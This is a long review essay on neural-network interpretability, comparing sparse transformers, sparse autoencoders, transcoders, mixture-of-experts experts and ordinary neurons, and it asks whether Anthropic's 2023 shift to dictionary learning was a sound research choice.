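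The transcoder had the advantage of sharing the layer's exact form, so Korznikov and colleagues also tried different numbers of active units and two other sparsity rules. The transcoder had higher cosines every time, at 0.56 to 0.72 compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the SAE. It also reconstructed the output more accurately, with about a quarter of the SAE's error in the main test. The researchers think the SAE can reach low error using directions that the model doesn't use, while the transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does with every input.

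### Squeezing clean neurons into mixed ones

The team used the same layer to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer to copy the sparse layer's outputs with an eighth as many neurons (1,024). The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, but its neurons no longer had one meaning each. One combined the roles of four unrelated sparse neurons, which promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

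On average, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a sparse neuron, while it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of a dense neuron's activity. The weights also reflected this mixing. A dense neuron's weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a weighted average of the corresponding sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

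The figure of 150 is probably too high. The method links a dense neuron to every sparse neuron that is active at the same time. Up to eight sparse neurons are active on each token, and some may be unrelated to the dense neuron. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons which often fire together are associated with similar sets of dense neurons. These sets would look similar even if the dense layer used different neurons for each sparse neuron, because the two averages come largely from the same tokens.

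Even so, the experiment gives a concrete example of what the superposition hypothesis describes, in a layer trained on natural language. Nearly the same computation can run on 8,192 fairly clean neurons or 1,024 mixed ones. The experiment also qualifies the 2023 argument about loss functions, in which Bricken and colleagues expected squared error to favor clean neurons more than cross-entropy does. The dense copy was trained with squared error, but with so few neurons and no limit on how many could fire, its neurons were still heavily mixed.

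### Do inactive neurons save compute?

A model can skip a neuron's computation only if it first determines that the neuron will contribute nothing. The Sparse Transformer computes all 8,192 activations before discarding all but eight, so it could skip nearly all of the second matrix multiplication, but not the first.

For one token, the first step in a sparse layer takes 8,192 × 256, or about 2.1 million, multiplications. The second takes only 8 × 256, or about 2,000. The dense layer with the same loss takes 1,024 × 256 for each of its two steps, or about 0.5 million in total. The sparse layer therefore takes about four times as much compute as the dense one even if the software skips every zero, and eight times as much if it skips none. Both increases are far below the 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse transformers.

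Sparse activity by itself seems to be cheap. In Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion parameters and squared ReLU activations, about 93% of activations in the MLP layers are zero, as *BitSparse* (2026) reports. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple L1 penalty can raise the share above 99% with a negligible effect on downstream tests. Their aim was speed, so this says little about whether the neurons became easier to interpret. But it does weaken the assumption that a model must perform much worse if only a few of its neurons can fire. (Other designers have been more cautious. The architecture in *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies TopK in the earlier layers and leaves the last ones dense to preserve their expressive power.)

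Zero activations make a model faster only with extra engineering. *Spark Transformer* (2025) describes a model that keeps about 8% of its MLP activations and uses a lightweight predictor to decide which ones. The predictor saves computation and, to the researchers' surprise, also improved the model's quality. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports that 90% sparsity made the MLP layers of a 5.8-billion-parameter model 2.1 to 3.3 times as fast on a GPU, depending on the kind of gate. On a CPU, the whole model ran 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast.

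These gains shrink when a computer processes many texts together, as commercial services usually do, because different texts use different neurons. If each text uses a random 10% of the neurons, a batch of 32 uses about 97% of them. At the Sparse Transformer's level of 0.1%, the same batch would use only about 3%. Extreme sparsity would therefore keep much more of its gains under batching, provided the active neurons could be identified without a full matrix multiplication.

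### Neurons inside mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts, which many large language models use, already select which parts of the network to run before running them. Herbst and colleagues compared neurons in these models with neurons in dense models by training simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time. The concepts included parts of speech, kinds of computer code and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language. If a probe can recognise a concept from a single neuron, the concept isn't spread across many neurons.

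One study compared 12 models, matching them by the number of parameters active on each token. Single neurons in mixture-of-experts models often did almost as well as the best larger groups of neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also beat a dense model of the same family that uses all 7 billion. The advantage was greater in models that route each token to a smaller share of their experts. It was smallest in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, though these models also differ in many other ways.

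The result fits the 2022 prediction that mixtures of experts would have less superposition, but the comparison favours the mixtures. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the best layer and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The expert's neuron therefore had less to distinguish than a dense neuron, which processes every token. Filtering could also leave an expert with mostly positive examples. If 90% were positive and nobody corrected for this, a probe that always predicted "yes" would get an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data.

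A good probe shows that a neuron detects a concept, but the neuron may detect other concepts too. For example, a neuron that detects LaTeX could also respond to something that none of the test texts contain. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

They then suggested that researchers interpret whole experts instead of neurons. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert. For most of the experts they examined, it could then identify which texts activated the expert with an F1 score above 0.8. One expert, for instance, closes brackets in LaTeX.

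In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion, partly from the same model, finding that experts are somewhat coherent but mostly mixed. They used SAE units to predict which tokens the router would send to each expert, took the 20 most useful units per expert, and grouped the units' descriptions into about 50 topics. If an expert had a single specialty, its 20 units should all fall under one topic. On average, the units covered 10.8 topics per expert in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment.

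Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an expert can handle unrelated subjects with little interference because those subjects rarely occur together. Second, training usually pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so if a batch contains few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

The difference between the two studies may come largely from the texts they used. Herbst and colleagues based each description on the 20 texts where the expert had its largest effect, so they could easily have missed its lesser roles, just as the SoLU evaluation missed those of neurons. The count of topics is also uncertain, because it depends on how finely one divides them and on the quality of the SAE. An expert can handle many subjects even if each of its neurons handles only one, so the results of Lasy and colleagues aren't direct evidence against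 cleaner neurons.

### One neuron per expert, at equal compute

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks every expert to a single neuron and removes the activation function. If $g_i$ is the weight that a gating network gives to neuron $i$, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i:\,g_i \neq 0} g_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i\, (w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x)$$

The gate selects eight neurons at a time, and several such groups run in parallel. To choose from a million neurons without scoring each one, the gate scores two lists of 1,000 and combines an entry from each, so the computation needed to choose grows only with the square root of the number of neurons. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the MLP parameters are active on any token. This is about the same share as in the Sparse Transformer, but here the model never computes the inactive neurons.

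Schug compared this layer with two kinds of dense layer and two mixtures of experts, using the same training compute for each. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on ordinary text. The new layer was competitive at all four compute budgets and generally had lower perplexity than dense layers. Removing the activation function lowered perplexity. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.2 without an activation function and between 20.6 and 21.1 with any of three common ones.

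This weakens the economic objection to very wide, sparse layers more than any other result in this line of work. But the comparison counts arithmetic operations, and Schug warns that the results don't translate directly into training time because current hardware is built for dense calculations. The largest training budget was also tiny by commercial standards.

There is much less evidence on interpretability. It comes from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories and concerns the groups of neurons that the gate selects. The group for "dog" resembled the groups for other animals, and the groups for different characters' names resembled each other. But the closest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Schug also took prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gate's selections with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction partway towards the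 other noun's adjective, so the selected neurons affect what the model recalls.

None of this shows that a single neuron in the layer has one meaning, and there is some reason to doubt it. Without an activation function, a selected neuron can add or subtract its output vector depending on the input, so it may play two opposite roles. The gate and the input weights also respond to different things, so a description of the neuron would have to cover both. Korznikov and colleagues' scoring method could be applied to these neurons with few changes, preferably with weak activations properly represented.

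## Do sparse autoencoders find better units than neurons?

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder (SAE) research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they had no list of a model's true features to check the SAE units against, so they looked for practical evidence instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, SAEs should already help with some task that people care about for other reasons, or at least come close to the best simple method.

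### Detecting harmful requests

The team tested whether SAEs could help recognise when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, a task that seemed to suit them. The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of an activation vector, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Because it has thousands of weights, such a probe might pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE units would have to rely on the main concepts, such as danger or violence, so the team expected it to cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

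They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from a chat model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. Other prompts combined harmful-looking text with an instruction that made the request harmless, such as an instruction only to repeat the text in capitals. The test set used jailbreaks and instructions that were not in the training set.

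The linear probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. About 20 units together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

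Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which uses all of the SAE's units. This probe scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction evidently lacked information that the probe needed to generalise.

The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. Early on, one unit separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but only because it responded to question marks and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such accidental patterns about as well. Smith and colleagues report that one of these methods was to read the texts that most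 strongly activate an ordinary linear probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with simpler probes on a wide variety of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes did better only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, the researchers describe their results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also suspect that reconstruction error, which SAE designers had been trying to reduce, is a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

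### What a probe can and can't test

Sam Marks, who had used SAE units to build circuits, argued that these experiments test whether relying on a few sensible concepts makes a classifier more robust, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. He saw no strong reason to expect greater robustness. Even if an SAE split every activation into understandable parts with nothing missing, a classifier that used only a few of those parts might not generalise better than one that used everything.

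Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the benchmark. An SAE that found the model's concept exactly would then do worse than a probe fitted to the benchmark's labels. A fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

These are good objections, and the DeepMind team had raised some of them itself. It couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few concepts in the model. One team member replied to Marks that the team had based its decision on several failed applications, a growing list of defects in SAEs, and successes that seemed niche or contrived. He would have been content with SAE probes that came close to linear probes, but thought such a large gap meant they had missed something important.

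The probing results also don't compare SAE units with neurons. They are evidence against the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability, but an SAE unit could detect harmful intent poorly and still be easier to understand than any neuron in the same layer.

By the end of their exchange, Marks and one of the DeepMind researchers largely agreed that SAEs are something like a clustering algorithm, which makes partial sense of activations without revealing the directions the model really uses. Marks had never needed more than that, but he recognised that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards an exhaustive and accurate account of a model, and he thought those people probably had to change their minds a good deal. Elhage and colleagues had wanted such an account in 2022, so the disappointment concerns one of the original reasons for looking for features.

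### Scores that nearly random directions can reach

If SAEs found a model's true features, the results should not depend much on how the SAEs are trained. Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that the units vary with dictionary size, and concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units of analysis. Bricken and colleagues had already seen units split in larger SAEs. This variation makes it hard to say which size gives the right list of features.

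In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual tests distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. (Three of them later built the Sparse Transformer.) They first ran an experiment like Conjecture's under harder conditions, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of units, both in total and active at once.

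When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three found only 3 of the 3,200, counting a match as a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, which applies a TopK rule to each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, though TopK's success in the easier case shows that the failure isn't inherent in every SAE.

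The next experiments used Gemma 2 2B, whose true features are unknown, and compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder trained normally. In another, the encoder stayed random apart from its thresholds. A third, less restricted version trained the decoder directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

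The mild version did about as well as a normal SAE. It scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90, and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. It matched or slightly beat the normal SAE on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the city's language as French.

However, "nearly random" overstates how random these directions are. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best of this SAE's 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with any given feature. A turn of 37 degrees could raise that to almost 0.7 (a calculation that isn't in the paper), so the mild handicap leaves plenty of room for learning.

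The stricter versions are better controls, and they did worse on some tests. With a fully random decoder, the SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 at editing facts, compared with about 0.73 for a normal SAE. But on a test of how well the single best unit recognised a concept, such as a text's language or topic, both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will track a concept by luck. Even with a random encoder, which fixes what each unit responds to apart from the threshold, about 30% of units had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

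Training therefore improves SAEs, but the common scores overstate by how much. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. Smith and colleagues use a deliberately bad SAE to illustrate another problem with the interpretability score. Most of its units respond to particular pairs of words and are easy to describe, while a few incomprehensible units, active on almost every token, do most of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent because every unit counts equally. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting units by how often they fire.

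### Steering with better labels

Another criticism came from AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025. Steering means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, and SAEs did worse at it than several simple methods. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

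Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the SAE units' labels, written by a language model, were partly at fault. They instead matched units with the tags people had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After filtering for units likely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each unit separately. On several of the sites' topics, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights.

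The paper's full title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but its text makes a weaker claim. SAE steering was still less effective than telling the model to mention the topic. The comparison with LoRA is also inexact, because the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting did better with the new labels too, so they were probably easier.

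Jørgensen and Hansen's best evidence is the rating for including the concept, where they mostly closed the gap between SAE steering and prompting. This suggests that many of the selected units influence the topics in their labels. But the method starts with the units that match a tag best. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the SAE has no unit for it.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

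One could respond to these results by using transcoders instead, since they recovered the Sparse Transformer's known neurons better than SAEs did. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders in their sanity checks, and don't claim that transcoders would show the same gaps. Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about transcoders, though they hadn't used them in the probing experiment.

The best-known application is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025. They replaced a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several later layers, and calculated how much each active unit contributed to other units and to the next word. In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found groups of units for Dallas,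 for Texas and for saying "Austin", which suggests that the model identifies the state before its capital.

Researchers had hoped to get this kind of explanation from features, and it impressed a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the negative results. He liked the tools for cutting huge graphs down to a readable size. He also liked that Anthropic accepted some manual adjustment of the units, which he took as a sign that the company no longer expected these units to be the model's true basis.

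But the study doesn't show that transcoders were necessary. As Arora and colleagues point out, Anthropic didn't report results from running the same tracing method on the model's own neurons. It tested neurons only with a simpler version of the method, which selected them by how active they were.

### Tracing ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in January 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. They began with subject–verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". In harder versions, other words come between the noun and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

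The model has about 459,000 neurons, each of which can have a different activation on every token, so switching them off one at a time would take far too long. Researchers instead estimate all the effects at once from gradients. If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is", the score of a neuron with activation $v$ is

$$\text{score} = (v_{\text{parents}} - v_{\text{parent}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

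Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "parents" and 1 after "parent", and the preference for "are" rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The neuron's score is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but in a deep network a larger change can have quite a different effect. The most common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations, but this is slow and often noisy. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which simplifies the model before taking the gradient. It treats the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the gate inside the activation function as constants, fixed at their values for that sentence.

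The MLP layers of Llama also multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, so a plain gradient would count their effect twice. For example, $x \cdot x$ is 9 when $x$ is 3, but the gradient times $x$ is 6 × 3, or 18. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication. It needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

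They tested each circuit in two ways. First they fixed all the neurons outside the circuit at their average activations, to see whether the circuit alone preserved the preference for the right verb. Then they fixed only the neurons inside it, to see whether the preference disappeared. The second test guards against circuits like the one for "mirror" in the Sparse Transformer, which the model could largely do without.

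Around 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. SAEs trained on MLP outputs needed circuits of about the same size. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in experiments on two Gemma 2 models.

Earlier researchers found neurons much worse than SAE units partly because they often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as their baseline instead of the neurons themselves. These coordinates come after the second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together, and they have no privileged basis. Circuits made from them were about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE units, but RelP removed the remaining difference.

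The circuits are more complex than their neuron counts suggest. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the model's preference. OpenAI's circuit for closing a string has nine connections, though the model and the task are much simpler. The tests on neurons also left the attention layers running as usual, so they don't explain how information about the noun reaches the verb.

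### Dallas again, without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues then studied Anthropic's question about Dallas, using the chat version of Llama. Their method identified 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

To check the groups, they multiplied the activations of all the neurons in one group by a constant. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's answer as their labels would suggest, but scaling the state group didn't change it.

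One neuron is automatically described as responding to the word "is" in references to state capitals. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital for most of 50 questions about different cities. For the Dallas question, that would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin". The neuron therefore seems to help with the step from a state to its capital for many states.

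The match with Anthropic's circuit is striking because the two teams studied different models with different units, but it is partly due to selection. Arora and colleagues knew which groups they were looking for, kept fewer than a tenth of the neurons, and chose the steering strength for each group from a range. The steering results show that the groups have roughly the right effects, but not that the 23 neurons explain the whole answer.

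### Few neurons, many meanings

The neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. For example, a neuron might respond to both plural nouns and chess moves. The agreement test has no sentences about chess, so the neuron would appear to detect only plurals. A circuit of 200 such neurons would pass both tests. Sparsity here describes how many neurons matter for one task, so it can't establish monosemanticity, which depends on everything a neuron responds to.

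In a gated layer, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Arora and colleagues describe each sign separately. Even when both descriptions are clear, the neuron often has two unrelated roles. One neuron in the agreement circuit is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. A third is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can".

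This makes the result compatible with Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings, in which SAE units were far easier to interpret than neurons. The ratings covered a unit's whole range of activation on ordinary text, while neurons in the circuits had to be useful only on a few kinds of sentence. Arora and colleagues didn't ask people to rate their neurons against SAE units or transcoder units.

Ordinary neurons may be good enough for finding which parts of a model drive a particular answer. They require no architectural change or second network, and they introduce no reconstruction error because they are part of the model. Researchers who propose a new dictionary or architecture should therefore compare it with an ordinary model's neurons, using a good attribution method. OpenAI compared weight-sparse transformers with dense models and found much smaller circuits in the sparse ones, but it found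 the dense circuits by pruning rather than attribution.

Arora and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the architecture of recent models may already make neurons easier to interpret. Gated layers may let a model pack in more features without losing sparsity, and mixtures of experts are sparse by design. If they are right, companies looking for better performance have produced some of the interpretability that Elhage and colleagues hoped to get by design in 2022.

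Neurons are much less suitable for listing everything a model represents. A neuron with two unrelated roles on the texts researchers examined could have a third on other texts. SAEs have not solved this problem either, since they miss rare features and give different units at different sizes. Even for a single question, 257 neurons are too many for most people to follow, and Arora and colleagues say that researchers still need better ways to group and describe them. A dictionary could be worth using for this if its units summarised many neurons accurately. To test this, researchers could trace the same behaviour in the same model with both kinds of unit, then ask people who don't know which is which to predict what the model will do.

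## Was the move a sound research decision on the evidence of 2023?

The evidence available in 2023 supports Anthropic's choice for its own team, and more clearly supports the choice of small groups to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models they could download. It gives much weaker support for leaving interpretable architectures to a handful of people across the whole field. These decisions need to be judged separately because the best use of one team's year can still be a poor choice if nearly every team makes it at once.

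### Research taste

Researchers call the skill behind such choices research taste. Chris Olah defines it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs*, he adds the ability to choose good ways of attacking them, and distinguishes taste from technique, such as skill at training models. Neel Nanda's definition in *My research process* (2025) is broader. It covers the intuitions and judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, including whether an odd result deserves a follow-up. Put together, taste is judgement about which problems and methods will repay work, before the results are in. (Neither man is a bystander here, since both worked on SoLU and later on SAEs.)

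A good decision can turn out badly. A project with a 10% chance of a result worth 100 is worth 10 on average, while a project with a 90% chance of a result worth 5 is worth 4.5. The first is the better choice even though it fails nine times out of ten. Nanda advises researchers to ask afterwards whether a result came from luck, execution or judgement. That is hard to answer for a single change of direction, and Olah points out that researchers get feedback on their research taste only a few times a year, because properly testing an idea often takes months.

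Whether the choice was sound in 2023 depends on what people knew at the time, or could have found out with little effort. Neither the disappointing SAE results of 2025 nor the Sparse Transformer's clean neurons show that it was wrong.

### Anthropic's choice for its own team

Anthropic announced in May 2023 that it was concentrating on trained models. At that point, neither interpretable-by-design neurons nor post hoc dictionary learning had produced a full list of features for even a small language model. SoLU had apparently hidden some features while exposing others, and Conjecture's SAEs had worked on artificial data but not clearly on a real model. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported encouraging results on a one-layer transformer in October, so the choice in May was riskier than it seems after reading that paper.

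The team's goal made the gamble more reasonable. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), published that same month, Olah described the current research as laying a foundation, above all by resolving superposition. An architecture that made another quarter of neurons interpretable would not have resolved superposition, whereas dictionary learning at least aimed to find all the features.

The move to dictionary learning also allowed faster work. Testing a new architecture requires training a new language model, and if its neurons are still confusing, the cause could be the design, the training settings or the method of judging neurons. Researchers can train dozens of SAEs on activations from the same model and compare them directly. Judging by its later size and hiring, the interpretability team probably had fewer than ten people at the start of 2023, so it could hardly have pursued both approaches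 seriously.

Anthropic had also spent a lot of time on architectures and published a prominent paper on them. Olah lists attachment to one research direction as a common failure of taste, and suggests that researchers regularly ask what they would work on if they started from scratch. By that standard, dropping the approach was a sign of good taste.

There was also an older reason for pessimism. In a 2019 comment on evhub's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that "principled model design" would need a lot of progress to compete with ordinary machine learning and automated architecture search. He was discussing whether interpretability would speed up AI capabilities, not whether neurons could be made interpretable. But anyone who wanted companies to adopt a design because it was easier to understand faced the same competition.

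Anthropic went too far in calling the approach non-viable. A team can justify dropping one project for a better one just by comparing the two, but "non-viable" is also a claim about what everyone else could achieve. A few unsuccessful attempts and a one-neuron counterexample were not enough to establish that.

### A model worth building even if nobody would use it

Anthropic itself made the strongest argument for continuing some architectural work. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a model without superposition could be a useful research tool even if it performed poorly, because it would give researchers a network trained on real text whose features were known.

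They thought a model without superposition or polysemanticity was within reach. In their toy networks, both appeared and disappeared in sharp transitions, so every model might have a regime in which neither occurs. They thought the main research risk was in making such a model perform well, rather than in making one at all. Bricken and colleagues later confirmed that they had held this view, and that a very large loss in performance would have been acceptable for research.

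The mixed neurons in their one-hot models were a setback, but the models still had some value for testing whether an SAE can recover the directions that a layer uses. For that test, researchers need to know the directions but not what each one means.

A one-hot layer would be too easy for this test. Its output is always a multiple of a single neuron's output vector, so one could find the vectors by sorting outputs by direction. If eight neurons can be active, each output is a sum of up to eight vectors, and the method has to separate them. A small language model with a few active neurons per layer would therefore have been a more useful test than a one-hot model, and a more realistic one than Conjecture's artificial data.

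In 2023, SAE research badly needed a way to test SAEs against known directions. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a metric that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does for a language model, and found nothing satisfactory. The share of known directions an SAE recovered would have been such a metric. The Sparse Transformer made it possible to measure this three years later.

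Not building a small test model looks like the clearest mistake in Anthropic's published programme. This judgement doesn't depend on hindsight, because the argument for building one had been in print since September 2022. An SAE might fail on a specially built model and still do well on ordinary ones, and Google DeepMind's team has a similar worry that tiny models may have quirks that don't generalise. But the same objection applies to artificial data, which the field used anyway, and even a flawed test could have exposed methods that fail under favourable conditions.

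### Groups that couldn't afford to train language models

The case for SAEs was stronger for a small group, because a failed idea took only a few weeks of its time. Nanda recommends projects with relatively quick feedback to people who are new to research, because they learn judgement by seeing many ideas succeed or fail. Many of the people who joined the field around 2023 were new to research.

Working on existing models also let small groups contribute without competing on compute. In a review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan highlighted the argument that interpretability would become comparatively more accessible to small groups as the leading models grew. Small groups have less of this advantage when designing architectures, at least if they want to show that a design remains competitive at scale.

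Much of the fast feedback in SAE research came from checking whether reconstruction error had fallen, or whether a language model could describe more of the units. Researchers could see both within a day, but neither result showed that the units were the ones used by the model being studied. Signs of this problem had appeared by October 2023 in Conjecture's tests on artificial data and in Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights.

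These were reasons to use better tests, such as changing a unit and checking the model's behaviour, as Cunningham and colleagues did, but they didn't justify a group with one graphics card designing architectures instead. Very small models were an exception. The researchers who examined SoLU at a hackathon used a one-layer model, and a few groups could have trained similar models as test cases without a company's budget.

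### The field as a whole

The field's division of effort resulted from many separate choices, most of them sensible, by people who read the same papers and often had the same mentors. A good argument for one more person to work on SAEs in 2023 did not necessarily still hold once many others were doing so. One of Olah's exercises is to ask how one's own research community might be wrong and to state the strongest version of a rival school's view.

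The crux is how quickly additional people stop being useful. Suppose that a line of research has a probability $p$ of being workable at all, and that $n$ people who pursue it succeed with probability

$$p\,(1 - e^{-n/s})$$

where a larger $s$ means that the problem can absorb more people before progress slows. Take a very pessimistic view of architectures, with $p = 0.1$, against $p = 0.5$ for SAEs. The table shows what happens if five people move from SAEs to architectures. All the numbers are invented to show how the argument works.

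| People on SAEs at first | $s$ | Chance of success lost on SAEs | Chance gained on architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 50 | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 300 | 50 | 0.01 points | 1.0 point |

With 50 people, the answer depends on $s$. Concentration was defensible if SAE research could usefully absorb all of them, and in 2023 there was an enormous amount to do. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. With hundreds of people, it is very hard to justify neglecting an approach that has even a 10% chance of working.

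The negative result on architectures should have had only a modest effect on outsiders, who could not inspect the models. Suppose a reader gave even odds that some architecture could make nearly all of a language model's neurons monosemantic. If one existed, a good team might still miss it 60% of the time. After hearing that the team had failed, the reader should lower the probability from 50% to

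$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5} \approx 38\%$$

Anthropic's researchers had seen the failures in detail and could reasonably be more pessimistic. If they thought they would have missed a workable design only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives a 17% chance that one existed. An outsider who simply adopted their conclusion was relying on unpublished evidence.

It is unknown how many people did so. The outside groups that published first had chosen SAEs before the announcement, and by-design work never stopped entirely, since Sharkey worked on bilinear layers and Tamkin on codebooks. The choice was easy to reverse because researchers who know how to train SAEs can learn to train sparse models, as Leo Gao did. The delay is harder to make up for, and it matters more to people who expect dangerous AI systems soon.

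### Rudin's older case for interpretable models

Researchers in 2023 could also have consulted a well-known argument against explaining opaque models after training. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

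An explanation can also make the right predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The same problem can arise with SAEs, because they can reconstruct activations accurately from directions that the model doesn't use.

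She also denies that models generally have to be opaque to be accurate. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and make much larger improvements.

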